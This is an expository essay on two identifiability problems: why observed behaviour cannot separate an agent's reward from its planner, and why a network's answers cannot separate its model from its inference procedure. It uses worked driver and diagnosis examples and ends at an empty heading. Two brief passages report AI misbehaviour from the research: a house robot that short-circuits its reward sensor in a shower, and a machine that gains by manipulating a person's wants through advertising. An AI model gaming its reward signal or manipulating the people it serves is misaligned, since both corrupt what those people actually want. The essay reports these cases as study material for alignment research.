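# Separating rewards from planning and models from inference: two parallel identifiability problems

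## What does each problem try to recover?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to work out what an agent wants from what it does. The behaviour of a person, animal or machine depends on what it wants and how well it acts on those wants, but an observer sees only the combined result. Neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on many numbers adjusted in training, pose a similar problem. A network that answers questions about uncertain matters may use some description of how the world works, but its answers also depend on how it gets from that description to an answer, and an observer again sees only the combined result. Researchers have mostly studied the two problems separately, using different terms.

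### What a driver wants

At any moment, someone driving to work is in some *state* (a position, a speed, a pattern of traffic) and can take various *actions*, such as braking, changing lanes or taking the next exit. Each action leads to a new state with some probability, because other cars are unpredictable. The *policy* is the rule that specifies what the driver does in every state, including states that have not yet come up. The *reward function* scores each action in each state and represents what the driver wants, such as a quick journey, a safe distance from other cars or a view of the sea.

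The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey the methods that economists and computer scientists have built on it. In this setting an ideally rational driver follows the policy that maximises the expected value of

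r(s₀, a₀) + β r(s₁, a₁) + β² r(s₂, a₂) + …

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and the action at step t, r is the reward function, and β is a discount factor between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less.

Real drivers fall short of this. They forget about roadworks, overrate a favourite shortcut, or look only one junction ahead. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, therefore add a *planner*, which maps a reward function to a policy and includes all the agent's biases and limits. If p is the planner, R the reward function and π the policy, then p(R) = π. Two people with the same wants but different planners may drive quite differently.

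In reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies a reward function and a training algorithm searches for a policy that scores well on it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes inverse reinforcement learning as the inverse of that mapping, from behaviour back to a reward function. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) introduced the problem as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". This definition fixes the planner in advance by assuming that the behaviour is optimal.

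Driving is easier to demonstrate than to specify. It was already the standard example when Abbeel and Ng (2004) wrote, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that they could drive competently but could not confidently write down how much weight a good driver gives to speed, following distance, lane changes and pedestrians. Copying the behaviour is easier than recovering the reward function, but a machine that blindly repeats the demonstrated trajectory will fail because the traffic is different each time.

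A copy of the driver's whole policy, rather than of one trajectory, would cope with new traffic, but it would still be fitted to the world in which the driver learned it. Rawat and Rust cite an experiment by Fu and colleagues (2018) on a simulated four-legged "ant". An agent trained by imitation failed completely when the experimenters disabled two of its legs. An agent trained with a reward function learned in a form that did not depend on the original body developed a new crawling gait. Economists want to recover rewards for much the same reason. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied so little that past behaviour does not directly show what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated Danish car owners' preferences and used them to compute how owners would behave under tax rates that the country had never tried.

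Another reason to recover the reward is the hope of doing better than the person. A machine that copies a driver can at best match the driver, but one that knew the driver's reward function could plan more carefully and find a better route to the same ends. Sometimes researchers want to study the reward itself. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) gives the example of a health economist who observes physicians' treatment decisions and wants to quantify the trade-offs between risk and benefit behind them. The largest published application of these methods that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a route-preference function with 360 million parameters, and they report an improvement of 16–24% in global route quality.

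### What a doctor infers

A doctor reading a positive test result illustrates the second problem. The doctor cannot see whether the patient has the disease, so uses the test result as evidence. A *generative model* (hereafter *model*) is a probabilistic description of how hidden causes produce observations. Here it has three ingredients: how common the disease is among such patients, how often the test is positive in people who have it, and how often it is positive in people who do not.

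The model runs from cause to observation. The doctor needs to go the other way, and Bayes' rule gives the correct answer:

P(disease | positive) = P(positive | disease) × P(disease) / P(positive)

The vertical bar means "given". P(disease) is the *prior*, the probability of disease before the test. P(positive) is the sum of the probabilities of having the disease and testing positive, and of not having it and testing positive. The term on the left is the *posterior*, the probability of disease once the test result is known.

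An *inference procedure* maps a model to answers. Applying Bayes' rule exactly is one procedure, and with one disease and one test it takes a line of arithmetic. With many interacting causes, the exact calculation takes too much computation, so people and machines use approximations. In *Bayesian models and neural networks*, Griffiths, Dasgupta and Grant describe several that a neural network can carry out. One kind of network stores sample causes drawn from the prior, weights each by how well it accounts for the observation, and averages them. Another, an inference network, learns from many worked cases to produce an approximate posterior for a new observation without redoing the calculation.

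Such shortcuts produce their own characteristic errors. Griffiths and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which Dasgupta and others trained a very small inference network, with only two hidden units, on problems that stated the prior and the test's reliability. The network did significantly better on problems whose answers resembled those in its training than on unfamiliar ones, much as people reason better with believable probabilities. Because each problem supplied the model, the experimenters could attribute the errors to the inference procedure, a conclusion that the answers alone would not have justified.

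What does it mean, then, to say that a trained network "has" a model? Griffiths and colleagues work through the simplest case. Suppose the doctor records d yes-or-no findings x₁, …, x_d, each independent of the others once one knows whether the patient is ill. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior of the form

1 / (1 + exp(−w₀ − w₁x₁ − … − w_dx_d))

which is exactly the output of a network with a single layer of weights. Each weight wⱼ compares how strongly the presence and the absence of finding j favour the disease. The constant w₀ combines the prior with what the absence of every finding would indicate. With the weights set in this way, the network's output *is* the Bayesian answer.

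The network therefore has the model in a behavioural sense, because its answers match those that an inference procedure would produce from the model. People often mean something stronger, that particular parts of the network stand for particular parts of the model. This is doubtful even for the single-layer network, where no weight holds the prior alone. The model has 2d + 1 probabilities (one prior, and two for each finding), but the network has only d + 1 weights. Griffiths and colleagues' formulas imply that many models fit the same network, although the paper does not draw this conclusion. One can make a finding more frequent among both the sick and the healthy, and make the disease more common to compensate, without changing any weight. This ambiguity remains even though the inference procedure is exact and known.

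### What it takes to be identifiable

Something is *identifiable* when the evidence and stated assumptions together determine it uniquely, up to differences that do not matter for the purpose at hand. Wants, beliefs and the discount factor determine a policy, and Rawat and Rust ask whether one can invert this mapping to recover all three from the policy. This is impossible without further restrictions.

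Part of the reason is that a reward function contains more free numbers than a policy. With ten junctions and three possible turns at each, a reward function assigns thirty scores. A policy that gives each turn a probability has only twenty free numbers, because the probabilities at each junction must add up to 1. Even an observer who knows exactly how the driver plans therefore lacks ten numbers, which have to come from something other than the behaviour.

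Whether the shortfall matters depends on the purpose. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm may never find the expert's true reward function, but it finds a policy whose totals for each relevant feature, such as collisions or time spent in the middle lane, nearly match the expert's. This is enough to perform about as well as the expert under any reward that is a weighted sum of those features. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) notes more generally that much early work could ignore the ambiguity because every reward that fitted the data served the researchers' purposes equally well. The ambiguity became a problem when they used the recovered reward in a new environment.

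### Ambiguities that are harmless or curable

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sort the known ambiguities by whether more evidence could remove them. They attach rewards to states alone, which simplifies the mathematics.

*Representational* ambiguity concerns the units of the reward. Multiplying every score by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, changes no optimal choice in any environment. The scores (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) therefore describe the same wants, and one can agree to write every reward function on a scale from 0 to 1. Amin and Singh also include here the reward function that is the same everywhere. It makes every behavior optimal, so no experiment can rule it out, but an observer who assumes the agent wants something can set it aside.

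*Experimental* ambiguity arises because the observer has seen too little. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may be that only x is rewarding, or that another square, y, is mildly rewarding too and the agent passes through it whenever a shortest path allows. The observer cannot distinguish these explanations from one maze, but can do so by moving the walls. When x is at least eleven steps away and y at most four, the agent goes to y, which shows that y has value and gives some idea of how much.

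An experimenter with full control over the environment can closely estimate how much an agent values each state relative to the best and worst ones. Amin and Singh first have the agent choose between pairs of states, as in a knockout tournament, to find the best and the worst. They then have it choose between getting each remaining state for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst, adjusting the odds until the agent is close to indifferent. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. They concede that such control is unrealistic, but even a restricted choice of mazes helps. In their simulations on a ten-by-ten grid, where the most valuable square was worth 10, the largest error on any square averaged more than 5 for the best method confined to a single maze.

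In a subtler case, which Rawat and Rust restate from Ng and colleagues (1999), two different reward functions produce the same policy. Starting with one reward function and an arbitrary bonus for each state, we can construct another by adding to each action's reward the discounted average bonus of the next state and subtracting the bonus of the current one. A driver, for example, might gain points for approaching the sea and lose them on leaving. Along any route these changes cancel, except for a term fixed by the starting point, so the policy stays the same. If the roads change, the old averages no longer match the new journeys, and the two reward functions can lead to different behaviour. We can therefore resolve this ambiguity too, by observing the agent in a different environment. Cao and colleagues (2021) proved that two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities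 determine the reward up to a constant, if we know how the agent chooses actions.

### The ambiguity about the planner

All these solutions assume that we know how the agent plans. Amin and Singh's agent is optimal, so each of its choices is reliable evidence of what it wants. Suppose instead that we don't know how well a driver plans, and the driver takes the coast road every morning although the motorway is quicker. The driver may love the sea and plan well, or may care only about time and badly overestimate the traffic on the motorway. Closing the coast road for a week might not help, because if the driver then picks another slow road by the water, both explanations still fit.

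The usual way to allow for human error is to assume that the agent makes random mistakes but is still more likely to choose better actions than worse ones. Armstrong and Mindermann object that people err systematically. A mistake that someone repeats every morning does not average out, so a method that allows only for random mistakes will treat it as a preference. They call the resulting problem a further kind of unidentifiability, beyond Amin and Singh's two, and prove that without assumptions about the planner, no amount of observed behaviour can rule out any reward function.

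To outperform the driver, a machine must know which parts of the driver's behaviour are mistakes, which is the question in dispute. If it assumes that the driver plans perfectly, the reward function it recovers makes the driver's own route the best one available, leaving nothing to improve.

A *decomposition* of an observed policy is a planner and a reward function that together reproduce it. The term extends naturally to a network's answers, where a decomposition is an inference procedure and a model that together reproduce them. The model corresponds to the reward function, and the inference procedure to the planner. This extension is an analogy, not a result from either literature. A doctor who overestimates patients' risk of a disease may believe it is more common than it is, or may have the right figures but combine them badly. The same is true of a network trained to do the doctor's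 job.

For the driver, the problem is whether knowing what the driver would do in every possible situation would let us distinguish what the driver wants from how the driver plans. For the network, it is whether knowing its answer to every possible question would let us distinguish its model from how it reasons with that model.

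## Why can behaviour not separate a reward from a planner?

An observer who knew what a driver would do in every situation could not work out from this alone what the driver wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) set out the full argument in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, an early version of their paper on Occam's razor. The proof takes one line once the terms are defined.

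The setup is a Markov decision process without a reward function. In the driver's case, this is the road network and its traffic. A reward function assigns scores between −1 and 1, and a policy assigns one action to each state. A planner is any function from reward functions to policies, even if the policy it returns scores poorly on the reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann decompose the observed policy π into a planner p and a reward R, and call the pair *compatible* with π if p(R) = π. They also assume that the observer knows π perfectly, so any remaining ambiguity cannot come from a lack of data.

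**Theorem 1.** For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

*Proof.* Let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. Then p(R) = π.

The observed policy therefore doesn't rule out any reward function. It rules out only planners that don't return π for any reward function. Any other planner could be the driver's, paired with a reward function for which it returns π.

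### Five explanations of one journey

Suppose a driver passes three junctions on the way to work and at each can take either the coast road or the motorway. The two roads rejoin before the next junction, so each choice affects only one stretch of the journey. The driver's policy is coast, coast, motorway. Each cell in the middle columns below gives the coast road's score, then the motorway's.

| Decomposition | Junction 1 | Junction 2 | Junction 3 | How the planner chooses |
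|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased planner, reward for saving time | −0.5, −0.3 | −0.4, −0.2 | −0.9, −0.3 | Takes 0.3 off the motorway's score, then picks the higher |
| The same pair, both parts negated | 0.5, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2 | 0.9, 0.3 | Adds 0.3 to the motorway's score, then picks the lower |
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Ignores the scores and returns coast, coast, motorway |
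| Greedy planner, reward for following the policy | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Picks the higher |
| The same pair, both parts negated | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Picks the lower |

The first row is the kind of explanation most people would give. The motorway is quicker at every junction, but the driver overestimates its traffic, which lowers the motorway's score by 0.3. At the first junction, the driver scores the coast road at −0.5 and the motorway at −0.6, and takes the coast road. The driver takes it again at the second, where the scores are −0.4 and −0.5. At the third, the coast road is so slow (−0.9 against −0.6) that the driver takes the motorway despite the bias.

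The indifferent planner contains the whole policy, and the reward has no effect. On this account the driver has no wants and just happens to drive this way. The greedy planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate score, without looking ahead. It is paired with a reward function that contains the policy, giving 1 for doing what the driver does and 0 for anything else. A perfectly rational planner would produce the same behaviour with this reward, because following the policy earns the top score at every step. The driver then never makes a mistake, and turns onto the coast road for its own sake. These pairs are *degenerate* because one of the two parts contains the whole policy.

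The negated pairs depend on a general construction. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negation of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R). In other words, −p reverses the sign of every score and then plans exactly as p does. If we give −p the negated reward, the signs reverse twice:

−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

So for every convincing decomposition an observer finds, another with exactly the opposite reward fits the behaviour equally well. In the second row, the driver wants to waste time and finds the motorway more attractive because they think it is slower than it is. They then reliably take the option that looks worse to them. The values for the coast and the motorway are now 0.5 and 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5, and 0.9 and 0.6, so picking the lower number each time gives coast, coast, motorway.

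### Counting the planners

We can check whether such planners are rare by counting how many of the planners that fit the behaviour point towards a sensible reward. This count is not in Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, but it follows from their definitions.

With two possible actions at each of three junctions, there are 2³ = 8 policies. If each of the six scores is either −1 or 1, there are 2⁶ = 64 reward functions. A planner assigns one of the 8 policies to each of the 64 reward functions, so there are 8⁶⁴ planners, or about 6 × 10⁵⁷.

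For any reward function R, 8⁶³ planners turn R into coast, coast, motorway, because the planner's output for R has to be that policy but its outputs for the other 63 reward functions can be anything. Seeing the policy therefore eliminates exactly seven-eighths of the planner–reward pairs for each reward function.

An observer who thinks in probabilities gets no further. Suppose that the observer's beliefs about the planner do not depend on the reward. The probability of seeing policy π, if the reward function is R, is then

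P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) P(p)

where the sum runs over all planners, and P(π | R, p) is 1 if p(R) = π and 0 otherwise. If every planner is equally likely beforehand, this comes to 8⁶³/8⁶⁴ = 1/8 for every R. Bayes' rule then leaves the probability of each reward function exactly where it was, whatever the observer believed about the driver's wants to begin with.

The observer does learn something about the planner. About one planner in 5,000 never returns the observed policy, so it can be ruled out. The indifferent planner, which returns that policy whatever the reward, becomes eight times as probable as before. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) states the general point using entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The reward and planner together carry more information than the policy. In this example, they carry 198 bits and the policy carries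 3.

Once the observer favours some planners over others, the journey can change their beliefs about the reward. If the observer is certain that the driver is greedy and takes the coast road whenever the scores tie, only nine of the 64 reward functions lead to the observed policy. If the observer is only 90% confident of this and spreads the other 10% evenly over all planners, the journey multiplies the odds of each of those nine against any reward function outside the nine by 73. But if the observer puts the 90% on the negated planner instead, the same journey multiplies the odds of the nine opposite reward functions by 73.

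Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". Hume argued in the eighteenth century that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. Here the behaviour is the "is" and the reward is the "ought", and one cannot infer the reward from the behaviour without an assumption about the planner, which is how wants influence behaviour.

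The comparison with Hume's is-ought gap fits the logic of the problem better than its subject matter. What a driver wants is arguably a psychological fact, and it becomes an "ought" only when someone decides that a machine should pursue it. *The Specification Trap* (2025) places Hume's gap at this later step. Inverse reinforcement learning treats descriptive facts about human behaviour as instructions for a machine, which the paper calls "the is-ought gap presented as a modeling choice". A complete theory of the planner would close the gap that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, but would not by itself show that a machine ought to give people what they want.

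### What a machine risks by acting on its inference

One objection to the negated pair is that it is the same explanation in different notation. A commenter on *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*, a blog post about the theorem, imagined a chess program that picks the move with the highest score, and a second program that negates all the scores and picks the lowest. On a computer that stored positive and negative numbers the opposite way round, the second program would activate exactly the same wires as the first does on an ordinary computer. The commenter concluded that rational and anti-rational differ only in how we describe the program.

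That may be right, but the choice of description matters once a machine acts on it. Suppose a machine takes over the driving and uses the first row of the table. It chooses the motorway at all three junctions, which raises the total from the driver's −1.2 to −0.8. If the second row is correct, the same decision lowers the total from 1.2 to 0.8, the worst result of the eight possible policies.

There is a limit on how well any machine can protect itself against getting the reward wrong. The *regret* of a policy π under a reward function R is how much expected reward is lost by following π instead of the best policy. It equals V*_R − V_R(π), where V_R(π) is the expected total reward from π under R and V*_R is the highest expected total that any policy achieves. A policy's worst-case regret is its largest regret under any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every policy's worst-case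 regret is at least half the largest worst-case regret of any policy.

The proof again sets R against −R. Every policy's value under −R is minus its value under R, so when we add the policy's two regrets, its own value cancels:

[V*_R − V_R(π)] + [V*_−R + V_R(π)] = V*_R + V*_−R

The right-hand side is the difference in value between the best and worst policies under R, because the best policy for −R is the worst for R. For the R that makes this difference greatest, it is also the largest regret any policy can have. The regrets of π under R and −R add up to this difference, so one of them must be at least half of it. By Theorem 1, both R and −R are compatible with whatever the machine has observed, so no amount of observation lowers the bound.

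On the three-junction journey, where each score can be anything from −1 to 1, a fixed route can have a regret of 6, since the total may be −3 when 3 was available. Tossing a fair coin at each junction limits the regret to 3. A machine with no information about the planner can thus halve its worst-case regret by acting at random, and by the theorem it cannot do better. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a similar case, in which only one of two states is valuable and the agent does not know which. Its best option is to alternate between them, which loses half the attainable value whichever state is valuable.

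Armstrong and Mindermann took the idea from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, by Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017). In that setting, a machine receives its reward directly, but a fault may have altered the signal. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reading. A *corruption function* maps the true reward to the observed one, much as a planner maps a reward to a policy. Everitt and colleagues measure rewards from 0 to 1, so they can replace each true reward R with 1 − R and change the corruption function to undo the swap, which leaves the readings the same. The robot therefore can't tell whether the shower is worthless and it should bake cakes, or the cake signal is faulty and it should go back to the shower.

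A machine that can influence people faces a further difficulty in inferring what they want. Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* describes an agent that presses one button until an outside observer flips a switch, then presses another until the observer flips it again. Even though we know the agent's entire program, there are three natural accounts of what it wants. It may want to press the first button, and the switch forces it to stop. It may want to press the second, and the switch frees it to do so. Or it may want to press whichever button the switch has selected.

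Manipulative advertising raises the same question. A system that shows someone an advertisement and sees them buy the product may infer that they like it. If the person is always rational, the advertisement gave them new wants rather than overriding their old ones. Armstrong and Mindermann work out when a machine that aims to satisfy a person would act on this account. Even a machine that assigns the account a very low probability may gain by manipulating the person, as long as the new wants are easy enough to satisfy and satisfying them does little harm as judged by the old ones.

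### Why more environments do not help

Changing the environment removes experimental ambiguity, as Amin and Singh showed with their mazes, but Armstrong and Mindermann state in their abstract that observing the agent in enough environments cannot resolve the ambiguity between reward and planner. To see why, let the planner take the environment E as a second input, so that p(R, E) is the policy the agent follows in E. Suppose an observer records the agent's policy in any number of environments. The planner that returns the recorded policy for each environment, whatever the reward, is compatible with every R. The negated pair also fits the records, because −p(−R, E) = p(R, E) in each environment.

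Suppose the observer closes some roads and opens others, then watches the driver at the same three junctions again. There are now 8 × 8 = 64 possible results, and therefore 64⁶⁴ planners. Each reward function is compatible with 64⁶³ of them, so every reward function still has an equal share.

Amin and Singh's tournament between states depends on their assumption that the agent is optimal. An agent that always minimises its own reward makes the same choices as an optimal agent with the opposite reward. The tournament would still finish normally on such an agent, but it would report the agent's worst state as its best.

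Their setting attaches rewards only to states, which removes one of the degenerate pairs. In general, one cannot reward an action without also rewarding the state it leads to, so the reward for following the policy is no longer available. The indifferent planner and the negated pair remain possible because neither depends on that reward.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a companion result, that one can recover how an environment works from an agent's goals and its policies for pursuing them. The result also requires a limit on the agent's regret, which is an assumption about how well the agent plans.

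### Is the theorem trivial?

Armstrong and Mindermann call their proof trivial and the result "not surprising", given that they place no restrictions on the planner. Everitt and colleagues say the same of theirs, since the observed reward has no connection with the true one when corruption is unrestricted. A planner that ignores what a person wants is not a plausible model of a human mind. If excluding such planners removes the difficulty, the theorem might seem to tell us little about people.

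The published reviews of Armstrong and Mindermann's conference paper include versions of this complaint. One reviewer found little novelty in the theorem, because Everitt and colleagues had already proved it for corruption functions, and advised Armstrong and Mindermann to emphasise more their argument that a preference for simple explanations does not exclude the degenerate pairs. Another reviewer objected that the ambiguity of rewards is well known and that existing methods still perform closely enough, some with guarantees. A third valued the theorem for its generality and as a theoretical reason to study how people's planning goes wrong.

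The reviewer who called for less emphasis was right about the novelty. The claim about performance holds for a machine that only has to match the driver, but it does not help one meant to do better, because the first two rows of the table imply conflicting meanings of "better".

A commenter on Armstrong's post made the most direct attempt to exclude the absurd pairs by observation. That morning the commenter had picked up a knife and made a sandwich, though they could have stabbed themselves in the stomach. The commenter argued that if people were anti-rational, this would mean they had wanted the stabbing, and that one such example is surely enough to reject the idea. Armstrong replied that rejecting any particular reward function is easy, but that a great many others remain and each rejection adds an assumption. The example does rely on an assumption, because the sandwich alone would fit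 either account, and the commenter excludes the anti-rational one by knowing that they did not want to be stabbed. Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumption" for an assumption of this kind, which favours one decomposition over another when both produce the same behaviour.

The commenter doubted that this matters much, since there are many natural assumptions to choose from. The main disagreement is whether a few obvious ones are enough, which the theorem cannot settle. There is some evidence, though, that excluding absurd planners still leaves serious ambiguities.

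Armstrong and Mindermann give a poker example in which both planners are reasonable. Alice has a very strong hand that only one possible hand of Bob's can beat, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. She calls his bet instead of folding. She may want the money and expect to win because the odds favour her hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and expect to lose because his manner suggests he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites for this one decision, yet under either explanation Alice acts rationally given her beliefs. One could learn more by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards, but only by assuming something about how she plans in that situation.

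An experiment by Evans and colleagues (2015), which Armstrong and Mindermann re-examine, supports the same conclusion. The experimenters simulated people walking to restaurants and allowed only six planners, none of them absurd. Some of the simulated people chose with random error, and some were liable to give in to the temptation of a nearby doughnut shop. With so few planners to consider, the method recovered the planner and part of the reward fairly well. Even so, some results left open whether a person chose very erratically or did not foresee temptation. Armstrong and Mindermann add that erratic choice is hard to distinguish from a reward that differs little between restaurants.

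People routinely work out what others want. *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* attributes this to the similar assumptions evolution has given us, and uses clickbait as an example. Clickbait is roughly content that people are likely to click on but would not, on reflection, want to see. Programmers who want a neural network to detect it must first label some examples, then correct the network's mistakes and decide when it is good enough. At each stage they rely on their own sense of what readers really want, which they could not have found in a record of the readers' clicks.

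## Why can a network's outputs not separate a model from an inference procedure?

Suppose a network has learned to estimate the probability that a patient has a disease from the results of two tests. One patient in ten has the disease. Each test is positive in 80% of people with the disease and 20% of people without it, and the results are independent given whether the patient is ill. The network returns a probability of 0.64 if both tests are positive, 0.10 if exactly one is, and about 0.007 if neither is.

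Bayes' rule gives the same answers. The arithmetic is easiest in *odds*, the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. Before any test, the odds are 1/9. A positive result is four times as likely in a sick person as in a healthy one, so it multiplies the odds by 4, the test's *likelihood ratio*. A negative result divides the odds by 4. Two positive results give odds of 16/9, or a probability of 16/25 = 0.64.

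The network may contain these figures and apply Bayes' rule to them, but at least three other explanations predict exactly the same answers.

| Decomposition | Model | Inference procedure | Odds if both tests are positive | Odds if neither is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inference | Prior 0.1, likelihood ratio 4 | Applies Bayes' rule | 1/9 × 4 × 4 = 16/9 | 1/9 ÷ 4 ÷ 4 = 1/144 |
| Stored answers | A list of the answers | Looks up the answer | 16/9 | 1/144 |
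| Even prior | Prior 0.5, likelihood ratio 4 | Applies Bayes' rule, then divides the odds by 9 | 1 × 4 × 4 ÷ 9 = 16/9 | 1 ÷ 4 ÷ 4 ÷ 9 = 1/144 |
| Strong tests | Prior 0.1, likelihood ratio 16 | Counts the evidence at half weight | 1/9 × √(16 × 16) = 16/9 | 1/9 ÷ √(16 × 16) = 1/144 |

In the even-prior model, half of all patients have the disease. Its procedure corrects for this by subtracting ln 9 from the logarithm of the odds (the *log-odds*), which is the same as dividing the odds by 9. In the strong-tests model, the tests are too accurate, with positive results in 94% of the sick and 6% of the healthy. Its procedure corrects for this by halving the effect of the evidence on the log-odds, which is the same as taking the square root of the factor by which the evidence multiplies the odds. When exactly one test is positive, the two results cancel, and every row gives odds of 1/9.

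A decomposition of a network is a pair of a model M and an inference procedure I for which I(M) = f, where f is the network's complete set of answers. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof carries over because, for any f and any M, I can be the constant procedure that returns f whatever model it receives. The answers therefore do not rule out any model, even one of an unrelated subject. This general argument does not seem to appear in research on neural networks, although several special cases do.

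Asking the network more questions does not help. Suppose it also gives the probability of disease after a single positive test, which is 4/13, or 0.31. The even-prior and strong-tests pairs give 0.31 too, and the list of stored answers only needs another entry (though with twenty tests it would need over a million). Asking how likely the first test is to be positive doesn't help either. The correct answer is 0.26, while the even-prior model by itself implies 0.50 and the strong-tests model 0.15. The procedures in the table don't cover this question, but extending them makes both pairs give 0.26. The even-prior procedure divides the model's prior odds by 9 before calculating anything. The strong-tests procedure takes the square root of each probability that the model gives for a test result, then rescales them to add up to 1, which turns 94% and 6% back into 80% and 20%. Both pairs then match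 the first row on every other question about the disease and the tests.

The rows differ in more than notation, although someone might object, as with the negated planner, that a procedure which corrects the model before using it really contains the right model. Here the difference matters once someone takes the model out and uses it elsewhere. With exact inference, the even-prior model gives a patient with two positive tests a 94% chance of being ill, and the strong-tests model gives 97%. An engineer who replaced the half-weight procedure with an exact one to improve the network would make its answers worse.

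### Excluding tables and constant procedures

A list of answers hardly seems to be a model, and a procedure that ignores its model hardly seems to be inference. We can exclude either one only by adding a condition that doesn't come from the outputs.

The list does not describe how a hidden cause produces observations, as we might require of a model, but we can easily turn it into a description that does. If all four combinations of results are equally common, and patients with each combination are ill as often as the list implies, then 21% of patients have the disease. Among the sick, 76% have two positive tests, 24% have one, and fewer than 1% have none. Among the healthy, the figures are 11%, 57% and 32%. This is a proper generative model, and applying Bayes' rule to it returns exactly the stored answers.

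We could exclude the rewritten list by requiring that the tests be independent given the disease, because in that model they are not. But this condition is a claim about the disease that we can't learn from the network's answers. It also leaves more than one model. If a third of patients are ill, and each test is positive in 94% of the sick and half of the healthy, exact inference again gives 0.64, 0.10 and 0.007. Several models fit because, as Griffiths and colleagues' formulas imply, a model has more probabilities than the network has weights. Choosing among them takes still more information, such as how common the disease is.

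We can exclude the constant procedure by requiring the answers to depend on the model. But a slightly more elaborate procedure meets that requirement by returning the network's answers for one wrong model and doing exact inference on all the others. We could exclude this too by requiring the procedure to apply the same rule to every model, but that still allows rules such as dividing the odds by 9 or counting evidence at half weight. The obvious way to exclude both is to require exact inference.

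That condition is unrealistic for most networks of interest, which have to approximate. *Complex Probabilistic Inference* (Gershman and Beck, 2017) reviews approximation methods, some of which distort probabilities much as the half-weight procedure does. Simulated annealing, which searches for likely hypotheses, raises the model's probabilities to the power 1/T, where T is an adjustable "temperature". At T = 2, this halves all log-odds, including the prior's. A model with prior odds of 1/81 and tests with a likelihood ratio of 16 would then give the same answers as the network.

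Even when we know the model, we may not be able to tell from behaviour which approximation produced it. People often give different answers to the same question, and some psychologists infer from this that people reason by drawing a few random samples from the posterior. Gershman and Beck point to a rival explanation that Beck and others proposed in 2012, in which the inference is deterministic but systematically suboptimal.

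### Why training does not choose between them

Engineers usually train a network *end to end*, adjusting all its weights together to reduce a single score, the *loss*. A common loss for a network that outputs probabilities is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. In the diagnosis example, 10% of patients have two positive tests, 32% have one and 58% have none. The network's average loss is 0.193, the lowest that any function of the two test results can achieve. All four decompositions give the same answers, so they all have this loss.

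If the inference procedure is flawed, a false model can have a lower loss than the true one. Suppose the network can only count evidence at half weight. With the true likelihood ratio of 4, it would give a patient with two positive tests a probability of 0.31 instead of 0.64, and its average loss would be 0.223. Training would raise the likelihood ratio to 16, where the loss is again 0.193.

If training can adjust both parts, the result depends on where it starts. Let b be the log-odds of disease in the model and λ the logarithm of the tests' likelihood ratio. Let c be a correction that the procedure adds to the log-odds, and w the weight that it gives to evidence. The network's output, as log-odds, is

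(b + c) + wλ × (positive tests − negative tests)

A perfect fit requires b + c = −ln 9 and wλ = ln 4. These are two equations in four unknowns, so there are infinitely many solutions.

Suppose training starts with exact inference (c = 0, w = 1) and an uninformed model, in which the disease is as likely as not and the tests reveal nothing (b = 0, λ = 0). Training moves each number in tiny steps down the slope of the loss, with the same learning rate for all four. Because only the sum of b and c affects the output, the two always change by the same amount, and each ends at −ln 3. The slope of the loss is gλ with respect to w and gw with respect to λ, for some factor g, so w² − λ² stays at its initial value of 1. The only positive solution with wλ = ln 4 is w ≈ 1.40 and λ ≈ 0.99.

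In the trained model, therefore, a quarter of patients are ill and the tests have a likelihood ratio of only 2.7. The procedure was exact at first, but it now divides the odds by 3 and gives evidence 1.4 times its proper weight. The network's answers are perfect, and more data would not change any of these four numbers.

We know which numbers in this example belong to the model because we labelled them, but the weights of a real network have no such labels. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, a blog post, argues that labels can mislead even in a hand-built probabilistic model. Renaming a variable from "rain" to a random string would not change the mathematics, so the name is not evidence that the variable stands for rain.

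Commenters on the post replied that a system's structure still matters. One distinguished systems optimised end to end from systems whose parts engineers optimise separately, each for a job that people have defined. A hospital that estimated the prior from its records and wrote the inference code separately would know which part was the model and which was the inference procedure. Another commenter said that finding a network running a known inference algorithm on some large probabilistic model would be a big step forward, even if the model itself remained obscure. Engineers who build a system as a probabilistic model from the start already know which inference algorithm it runs.

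### Models fitted to approximate inference

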